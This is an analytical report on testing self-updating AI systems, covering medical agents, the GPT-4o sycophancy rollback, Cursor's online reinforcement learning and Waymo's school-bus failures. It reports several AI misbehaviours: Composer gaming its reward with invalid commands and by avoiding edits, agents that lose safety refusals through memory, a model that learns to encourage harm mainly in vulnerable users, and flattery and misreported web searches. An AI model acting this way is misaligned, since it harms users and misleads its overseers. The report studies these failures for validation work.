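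They tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 on the development notes to 0.47, but F1 on the validation notes was zero. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's summary for general readers, says the guide made the swings larger. The paper itself reports smaller swings on the development notes and worse overfitting, and the two scores make this account more plausible.

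The second remedy, a selector agent, worked better. After all seven rounds, it picked the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes, which prevented the collapse. But it picked the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms, discarding every later edit. The result is good evidence for keeping old versions and returning to them if needed, but much weaker evidence that the agent's editing was useful.

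The selector also missed the much better brain-fog prompt from round 2. The researchers could see that it was better only from the validation notes, and if they had used those notes to choose it, they would have needed a third set to test the choice.

The paper reports that the selected brain-fog prompt beat an expert-compiled keyword list by 331%, but the list flagged every note, so it was easy to beat. The prompt's F1 of 0.25 is still poor. At that score, even if the prompt found all six cases, it would also have raised 36 false alarms. For shortness of breath, the keyword list did slightly better than the agent (0.79 against 0.75).

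The same group had earlier success identifying notes that suggest cognitive decline. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) reports that the self-edited prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 on the notes used for refinement, compared with 0.87 for an expert-refined prompt. However, sensitivity fell from 91% on a balanced set of patients to 62% on a set with realistic prevalence.

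Sensitivity counts only patients who have the condition, so prevalence alone can't explain the fall, although the hospital attributes it to prevalence. Either the cases in the second set were harder to recognise, or the prompt had fitted the refinement notes too closely, or the labels were less reliable. An expert who reviewed the apparent misses judged the agent's reasoning appropriate in 44% of them, which gives some support to the last explanation. But the review covered only cases where the agent and the first reviewers disagreed, so it would not have found mistakes they shared.

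### Lessons from Boston tested in Beijing

The symptom study used notes from one institution, so it can't show whether a self-edited prompt transfers. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer directly with DxEvolve, a diagnostic agent.

DxEvolve starts with a patient's complaint and history and asks for examinations, blood tests or scans until it settles on a diagnosis, with a limit of 20 steps. After each training case it writes a lesson in three parts:

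- a description of the presentation, which the software uses to find the lesson again
- advice on which tests to order next
- advice on how to interpret the findings, including warnings drawn from mistakes

The software also records whether the agent's diagnosis in the original case was right. In later cases, the agent can search for matching lessons, and its instructions are to disregard any that conflict with the patient's findings.

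The lessons came from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The researchers tested the agent on 400 of these patients and used the rest to build the memory. They then applied the Boston lessons to 293 patients at the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing, 50 of whom had a diagnosis that was not in the Boston data.

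The paper emphasises the improvement over an older agent, which also investigates patients differently. Comparing DxEvolve with and without its memory gives a better idea of what the stored lessons contributed:

| Test patients | Gain in accuracy over the older agent | Gain from stored lessons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 400 patients | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| Beijing, 243 patients with diagnoses covered in Boston | 10.2% | 5.0% |
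| Beijing, 50 patients with other diagnoses | 17.1% | 4.5% |

These are averages over several language models, apparently in percentage points. The lessons helped at the second hospital, but only about half as much as at the first. When the agent used the original Chinese records instead of English translations, the gain from the lessons was 6.3%, so language doesn't seem to explain the smaller gain.

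The result for new diagnoses comes from only 50 patients, 39 with a liver abscess and 11 with a urinary tract infection. If the average gives both diagnoses equal weight, as the paper's description suggests, one more correct diagnosis among the 11 would account for the entire 4.5-point gain.

Weighting also matters for the other Beijing patients. Pancreatitis accounted for 174 of the 243 (72%) but seems to count for only a third of the average. The hospital's gain in practice would depend mostly on how much the lessons help with pancreatitis, which the overall average doesn't show. The agent was less accurate in Beijing than in Boston for appendicitis and cholecystitis but more accurate for pancreatitis. Ren and colleagues attribute this to local differences in testing and record-keeping.

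The evaluation was probably easier than a real move between hospitals. The researchers converted the Beijing records to the Boston format, which removed some of the differences that could make a lesson misleading. The evaluation also had the usual weakness of replaying records to test a system that acts. The agent could see only results that were already in the records, so it never had to deal with the consequences of ordering a test that the patient's doctors hadn't ordered.

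To find where useful lessons come from, the researchers looked at cases that the agent got right with its memory and wrong without it. Lessons from earlier mistakes were especially common in those cases. A hospital considering the memory would also want to see which patients the agent diagnosed correctly only without it, because there could be many of them even with a net gain of 5%.

Learning also slowed quickly. The first 1,000 Boston cases raised accuracy by about 9%, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%. A hospital might therefore freeze the memory after the first 1,000 cases and lose little, at least while its patient population stays the same.

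Because the lessons are text, clinicians can read them before use. Two doctors from Chinese hospitals, one of them from the hospital in the external test, rated 40 Boston lessons without knowing when the agent had written them. Later lessons averaged 4.47 out of 5, and early ones 4.17. A hospital receiving another site's memory could ask its own doctors to rate the lessons and look for habits specific to that site. This would be a lot of work because DxEvolve writes a lesson for every case.

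### A simulated clinic

Unlike stored records, a simulator can respond to any question the agent asks. *MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) introduces a sandbox of simulated outpatient visits to test whether agents improve with experience and whether they lose anything in the process.

Zhang converted 700 Chinese medical exam questions into cases. One language model plays the patient and answers from a profile, while a simple lookup program returns test results. The agent playing the doctor can ask questions, order tests and, in some experiments, consult a colleague before it gives a diagnosis and a plan. Another language model, the manager, has the correct answer and scores the result from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the diagnosis, 30% on the evidence and 20% on the plan. The manager then writes rules for the agent's memory, and before each decision the software retrieves up to three that seem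 relevant.

In one experiment, two groups of simulated doctors, one with its memory switched off, saw the same 500 cases in the same order. The middle 100 cases differed from the rest in their combinations of symptoms, the tests they required or their wording. Zhang calls these 100 cases the update, although the agent's software did not change during them.

| | Before (200 cases) | During (100 cases) | After (200 cases) |
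|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0.238 | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| Memory on | 0.230 | 0.348 | 0.277 |
| Difference | −0.008 | +0.003 | +0.035 |

The group without memory rose from 0.238 to 0.345 and fell back to 0.242. It couldn't learn from earlier cases, so the middle cases must have been easier for the agent, or easier to score well on. Memory made almost no difference during the update. Without this group for comparison, an observer would have seen the group with memory rise by 0.118 and might have concluded that its memory was adapting well to new conditions. Memory may have helped a little afterwards, but Zhang treats small differences of this kind as exploratory.

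This is a strong argument for running the previous version alongside the new one in a sandbox as well as in a hospital.

Zhang also tested whether later learning damages earlier skills. The 500 cases formed ten stages of 50. For each of the first nine stages, Zhang compared the score of the version that existed at the end of that stage with the score of the final version on the same cases:

retention = average over earlier stages of (final version's score − score of the version from that stage)

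A negative result means the agent got worse at things it used to do better. The result was −0.0087 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.017). This shows no clear loss, but the interval includes a loss about as large as the 0.035 advantage in the table. The agent could also have gotten worse on one kind of case without the average showing it.

The memory never deletes anything, but newer lessons can displace older ones from the three that the software retrieves, so forgetting would work differently here than in a retrained model. After three passes through the 500 cases, the memory held 4,500 records. The retention test may also be too lenient, because it reuses cases that the agent has already written lessons about. Fresh cases of the same kinds would be a harder test.

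In Zhang's other experiments, memory helped much more on familiar cases than on new ones. On the third pass with memory, the agent scored 0.430 on the 500 familiar cases, compared with 0.246 without memory. On 200 new cases, memory raised the score only from 0.335 to 0.385, which was not statistically significant once Zhang corrected for testing seven outcomes. The agent did need about one fewer question or test per visit. Roughly a quarter of the gain in score therefore carried over to new cases, and these came from the same exam source, so they were a much milder test than cases from another hospital would be.

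It isn't clear that the content of the lessons mattered either. When Zhang gave the agent lessons from unrelated cases instead of relevant ones, its score was 0.062 lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. The only reliable difference was that the agent ordered more tests when it had the relevant lessons. These experiments used Qwen-Turbo as the doctor, the weakest of the four models Zhang compared, and a stronger model might make better use of the lessons.

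### Safety lost through ordinary learning

The experiments so far measured whether agents got better at their main task, but an agent can improve at its task and become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise during self-updating without needing an attacker. They looked for it in agents' models, memory, tools and workflows.

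Models that trained on data they had generated gradually became less safe in every comparison. After training itself, one agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. In one model, a short round of safety training at the end recovered only part of the loss.

A coding agent's refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks in memory, even though its weights did not change. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

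In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Because a single bad lesson was enough to cause this, a check every few months could easily come too late.

The researchers also gave agents invented histories in which a certain response had usually succeeded. In a medical example, the agent told a gunshot patient to take deep breaths because reassurance had worked before. Across several scenarios, leading models acted against the interests of users or companies in most cases, but never when they had no memory. Because the histories were written to induce this behavior, the results show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it would.

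Changes to the workflow reduced safety in a less obvious way. Software optimised a coding agent's workflow for a standard programming test, and the result was a sensible-looking design that generates three answers and combines them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The programming test contained no harmful requests, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

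The question of transfer arises most directly with tools. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data. When the agent later used it on medical records, the program worked as intended but left in ages and postal codes that could help identify the patients.

Shao and colleagues tested eight language models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then use it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool had a flaw in 34.5% of all second tasks, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for example without checking a suspicious file first.

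The researchers propose scanning each tool for flaws before the agent stores it, then having a second language model judge whether the tool is safe each time the agent reuses it in a new context. They tested neither check, but their figures suggest that the second is necessary, because even a perfect initial scan would miss nearly half of the unsafe outcomes.

The same idea could apply to stored lessons. Before an agent followed the glucose rule at a new hospital, a checker could compare the units in the rule with those in the patient's record. This would work only if the rule and the record both stated their units and the checker looked for unit mismatches. If the checker is a second language model, it may overlook the same things as the first.

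### What success in a sandbox supports

None of these studies measured whether real patients did better. Ren and colleagues list studies with clinicians and current patients as a next step, and Zhang warns that the sandbox scores are "not deployment evidence".

Failures in a sandbox are more informative than successes. If a new memory makes an agent write harmful code in a test, developers have good reason to reject the memory, however artificial the test. A higher diagnostic score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned something about medicine or only something about the simulator.

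In Zhang's results, the simulator's formatting requirements had a large effect on one model's score. The model often failed to produce its actions in the required format. When a small program repaired the formatting without changing the medical content, the score rose by 0.122, about two and a half times the gain from memory on new cases. An agent that learned the format from experience could therefore appear much better at medicine even if its medical decisions had not improved.

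Simulated patients also reflect their builders' assumptions. Zhang's patients answer from a fixed profile, while real patients forget, contradict themselves and leave out things they find embarrassing. The available test results come from exam questions, which usually include the clues a candidate needs. Rules learned in that setting may work less well on patients whose results are missing or irrelevant. Two physicians checked 50 of the converted cases and found the intended diagnosis preserved in all of them, although one physician suspected invented information in two. This check shows that the cases are faithful to the exam, but it does not show that they resemble cases seen in a clinic.

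The manager's feedback is also unrealistic, because the manager has the correct diagnosis and scores every case immediately. In a hospital, the final diagnosis may come weeks later or never, so an agent that writes a lesson after each visit would often have to do so without confirmation that its diagnosis was right.

A sandbox would better test whether an update transfers if developers varied the simulated site. They could run the same cases with different laboratory units, without certain specialists or with different referral customs, and compare the old and new memory in each version. This would catch the glucose rule in minutes, without risk to anyone. The receiving hospital would still need a silent run on its own patients, because the sandbox would miss habits that depend on conditions nobody thought to vary. During that run, staff could start by reading the stored lessons that the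 agent retrieves most often.

Tests are also hard to time, because an agent that stores a lesson after every case becomes a new version each time. Two hospitals that start with the same memory have different systems by the end of the first day, and a test at one no longer applies exactly to the other. A practical answer is to let the agent propose lessons but not use them until testers have examined them as a batch, under statistical rules that limit how often a harmful batch is approved. The agent would then learn more slowly, but testers would have a fixed version to examine and an earlier one to restore.

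## Assistants updated from user feedback

The medical agents learned from stored records and simulated patients, but OpenAI and Cursor have updated commercial assistants using live users' reactions, which are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. OpenAI's update is well documented because it failed in public. Engineers designed and approved that update, so it was only partly a product of the system's experience. Cursor's process is closer to a self-update, since software turns users' reactions into new weights several times a day.

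### An update that trial users preferred

In April 2025, about 500 million people a week used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, whose default model was GPT-4o. On 24 April the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, and four days later began withdrawing it because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

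OpenAI trains each version partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April version, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used its memory of each user and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

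For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.50, while users rate them 0.60 and 0.90. User ratings make up 10% of the total weight, and two proposed changes would each add 20 percentage points. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, 0.67 to 0.62, but the flattering one scores higher with both, 0.70 to 0.65, so only a test of the combined version could reveal the problem.

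OpenAI did test the combined version, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good, but no launch test measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users | No reported obstacle to launch |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users (A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

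According to OpenAI, the expert testers were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is less forgiving. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. Either way, managers had to weigh the experts' impressions against good numbers, and they chose to rely on the numbers. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

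The release reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's rollback removed only the latest problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company returned to a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. The company wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A team that compares each version only with its predecessor can miss a fault that both share, so it should also keep an older version for comparison.

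In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. The second account added changes to the release process. Problems such as deception or a bad personality can now block a launch even when the user trial looks good, and the review includes sycophancy tests. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. Outside testers need these announcements because their results can quickly go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that the behaviour of one model interface reversed completely between tests two months apart.

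### Retraining every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

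0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This training method works properly only on data from the version being trained. After each change to the weights, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. This conflicts with lengthy validation. If testers held each version back for a week, Cursor would have to train on data from an outdated version.

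Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to reject.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

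1. The current version works for users, and software turns their responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. The new version runs through a set of automated tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it.

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each version. They report that in user trials, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These are also company figures, without sample sizes, margins of error or results for separate groups of users. Cursor built the benchmark from requests by its own engineers and researchers, so a new version could pass even if it became worse for beginners or for people using an uncommon programming language.

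Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail at a task. Engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward again after monitoring showed the editing rate falling.

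Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, because real users want their work done and will notice. That is plausible for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less convincing for a security flaw that nobody discovers for months. Users may also reward bad behaviour, and the GPT-4o update failed because many of them did.

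Stronger training on approval can make such exploitation worse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial of chatbots trained to earn "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. A moderate version raised the reaction rate by 9.7% and an aggressive one by 28%, but the aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The gains were largest in emotional conversations, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship, and a company that looked only at the average would have missed this.

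### Who rates and who stays

Users who rate responses are not a random sample. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 enjoy flattery and 8,000 prefer frank answers. In the first group, 20% rate responses, but in the second only 2.5% do. An update makes the assistant more flattering:

| | Users | Raters | Approve of old version | Approve of new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy flattery | 2,000 | 400 | 60% | 90% |
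| Prefer frank answers | 8,000 | 200 | 70% | 40% |
| Average over raters | | 600 | 63% | 73% |
| Average over all users | 10,000 | | 68% | 50% |

Measured approval rises by 10 percentage points while actual approval falls by 18. Randomly assigning users to the two versions doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from which users choose to rate.

The company could correct the figure by giving a weight of 40 to each rater who prefers frank answers and a weight of 5 to each of the others, which brings the new version's approval back to 50%. But a company usually knows a user's country or subscription, not whether they prefer flattery. It could instead ask a random sample of users for their opinion and follow up with those who don't reply.

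The bias grows when dissatisfied users leave. If half of them leave in the example, approval among the remaining raters rises from 73% to 85% even though the model hasn't changed. If the system retrains on those ratings, the rise would count as further evidence in favor of flattery. This feedback loop is like the one in which alerts distort hospital records.

Usage data includes people who never rate anything, so it avoids part of this problem. In OpenAI's trial, users of the April version were more likely to come back daily. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which heavy users had worse mental and social outcomes, on average, than other participants. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people might use a chatbot more. Even so, a system that treats every return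 visit as a success could learn to encourage dependence, and a trial lasting a few days would mostly measure whether people enjoyed the responses.

### Harm to a small group

An average can also improve while a few people suffer serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the number at risk could be much larger, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If an update lowered a wellbeing score by 50 points for that 0.07% and raised it by 2 for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.9993 × 2 − 0.0007 × 50, or 1.96 points, almost the same as if every user had gained 2.

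Training on user feedback can teach a model to direct harmful behaviour at the users most likely to approve of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some vulnerable users approved when the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

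Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The experiment shows that targeting can happen, but not how often it would in practice, because another language model played the users and their descriptions hinted at who was vulnerable. Testers can still use the method by running every new version on simulated users with known vulnerabilities and reporting those users' results separately.

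Behaviour learned from a small group can also spread to everyone else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant only for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality, and later training on the model's own outputs probably reinforced the habit. Staff and users noticed it before any standard test detected it.

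The goblins were harmless, but the same process could spread a harmful habit. Cursor, for example, is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If a company's programmers routinely accept code without tests, a model trained on their reactions may learn to leave tests out. Cursor would need to check that this habit doesn't spread to other customers through shared weights, and that the tailored version still suits teams at that company that work differently.

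### Releasing to a growing share of users

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, looks for problems and expands to a larger share. This can catch crashes, slow responses and common complaints while few people are affected. Cursor's falling editing rate is the sort of problem it should reveal early. OpenAI's main rollout took two days, so there was little time to stop it partway.

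Rare harm is much harder to rule out. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing no case among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = 3.0. With no cases among n users, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n:

| Users with no case of harm | Upper bound on rate | Equivalent among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
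| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,500,000 people |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150,000 people |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15,000 people |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,500 people |

A flawless trial with 10,000 users is compatible with harm to 150,000 people after full release.

The rule is for harms that would not occur without the update. Mental health crises also occur without it, so testers have to compare rates under the old and new versions. If 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis under the old version and the new one doubles that rate, a trial needs about 34,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new version raises the rate by only a fifth, the trial needs about 620,000 users on each.

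The calculations also assume that someone would recognise the harm. At the time of the April update, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so even a trial with a million users and no recorded cases would have given little reassurance. Early users must also resemble later ones. OpenAI's volunteer testing phase may help experts find faults, but volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic and experienced than average, so their approval is weaker evidence about other users.

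Harm that develops slowly is a particular problem for Cursor's approach. With a new version every five hours, the company could release more than 30 in a week. If a fault took a week to appear, engineers would have difficulty working out which version caused it, and rolling back one version would probably not remove it.

### Replaying real conversations before release

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a check that doesn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Software then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how often known kinds would occur. This is a retrospective replay for language models, and it can expose flattery even if users would have liked it, as long as the software is set up to look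 for it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the results from live use. Of the types that OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts also covered, 13 changed in rate by at least half. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and those tests correctly predicted seven. Across releases, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

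In the largest and by far the most serious error, the replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 types, the forecasts were no better, on the main accuracy measure chosen in advance, than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The replay seems most useful when an update changes behaviour substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning.

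The replay's coverage is also limited. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The test excluded people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to train on their data, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and conversations with attached files. A good result is therefore weak evidence for a company whose staff mostly upload documents. The replay also generates only one response per conversation, so it can't show whether weeks of small encouragements would make someone dependent on the chatbot.

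Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from a different population. These came from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who received free access in return for sharing their chats. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside testers could still use such data to find large differences between versions, but to estimate how often a model will misbehave, they would need recent conversations from the people who will use it.

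## Driving software taken to new cities

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities and builds one driving system, the Waymo Driver, for all of them. Engineers write each update and managers approve it, so the case shows little about systems that choose their own changes. It is still a good test of the validation steps, because Waymo has published its own and cameras on school buses recorded what happened after a faulty release passed them.

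### Steps before a release or a new city

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The evidence comes from several kinds of testing:

1. In simulation, engineers put the new version into conflicts that another road user starts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes such tests, which Waymo used before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The version has to do well against a model of a sober human driver who is watching the conflict.
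2. Engineers also return to collisions and near misses from earlier drives and simulate how they could have turned out. Together with the collisions that did happen, these give a predicted collision rate, which the company compares with a human one.
3. On closed courses, staff can stage situations away from public traffic.
4. On public roads, a trained specialist sits at the wheel and can take over.
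5. Driverless service then starts in stages. In four cities that Waymo added in July 2026, only employees could ride at first.

Developers usually begin in a new city by having people drive the cars. In Sacramento, Waymo (2026) sent out manually driven cars so that the system could gather data on local streets.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria the company uses to judge a release. For the criterion on traffic law, staff translate each rule into testable requirements, set passing scores for groups of scenarios, and compare the rate of violations per mile or per encounter with a target. A Safety Board then decides whether to release the version, how quickly, and how many miles it may drive in each city. It can allow fewer miles where the company knows less about local conditions. The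 paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how many illegal passes of school buses would block a release.

Driving with a specialist who can take over is a form of supervised use. When the specialist does take over, nobody sees what the software would have done next, so engineers have to simulate the following seconds to learn whether the takeover prevented a crash. Even this evidence from real roads therefore depends partly on a simulator.

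### The school-bus failures

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.)

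The software already had a feature that stops cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on. As with OpenAI's flattering update, the fault came from combining parts, here the feature and the new predictions, that were not obviously wrong by themselves.

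Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of the Atlanta incident led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a workshop because they all already had the new software.

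The Austin school district was counting too. It has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's letter of 20 November, which Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes, listed 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) and The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* supply the counts for December:

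| Date | Illegal passes in Austin since August | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 14 | Installation begins |
| 20 November | 19 | Installed on every car for three days |
| 1 December | 20 | |
| 19 December | 22 | Recall filed nine days earlier |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | |

Austin's counts can't establish that the fix reduced the rate of passes. The five in early November are hard to interpret because some of the cars may not have had the fix yet. The five after 20 November are clearer, and could reflect an improvement on the 14 in roughly the first 11 weeks of school. But the later period included holidays and had perhaps five or six weeks of classes. At the old rate, that many weeks would produce about seven passes, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 30% of the time.

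A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. But in Austin's figures to mid-January, most passes came before that date, so NHTSA must have counted later incidents, other cities or cases from Waymo's own data. NHTSA's total is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that examined the filing.

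Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and illegally passing a school bus leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### Why the fix did not end the passes

One reason is that the fix addressed only one fault. Waymo's filing with NHTSA attributes 12 citations to that fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had recorded 19 passes by 20 November, so at least seven must have had a different cause or one that Waymo had not identified.

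Some passes also happened too early for the August release to have caused them. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* reports that the district's videos begin in the first week of classes in August. Most cars did not have the release until weeks later. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine passes in Atlanta since May 2025. The engineers seem to have repaired a real defect, but other defects with the same visible result remained.

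The cause of one later pass is partly known and involved a human decision. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

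In this case the software did what the fix required until a remote worker overrode it. Remote workers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they also make their own. If cars asked for help at 1,000 school buses a week and workers were right 99.9% of the time, they would still give about one wrong answer a week. A company that validates the software without the remote workers is testing only part of the system that operates on the road.

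The other explanations are conjecture. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers suspected the software had trouble recognising the signals. The question the software sent to the remote worker is consistent with that, but a single question is weak evidence. The new NHTSA query is meant to find out what caused the incidents that happened after the fix.

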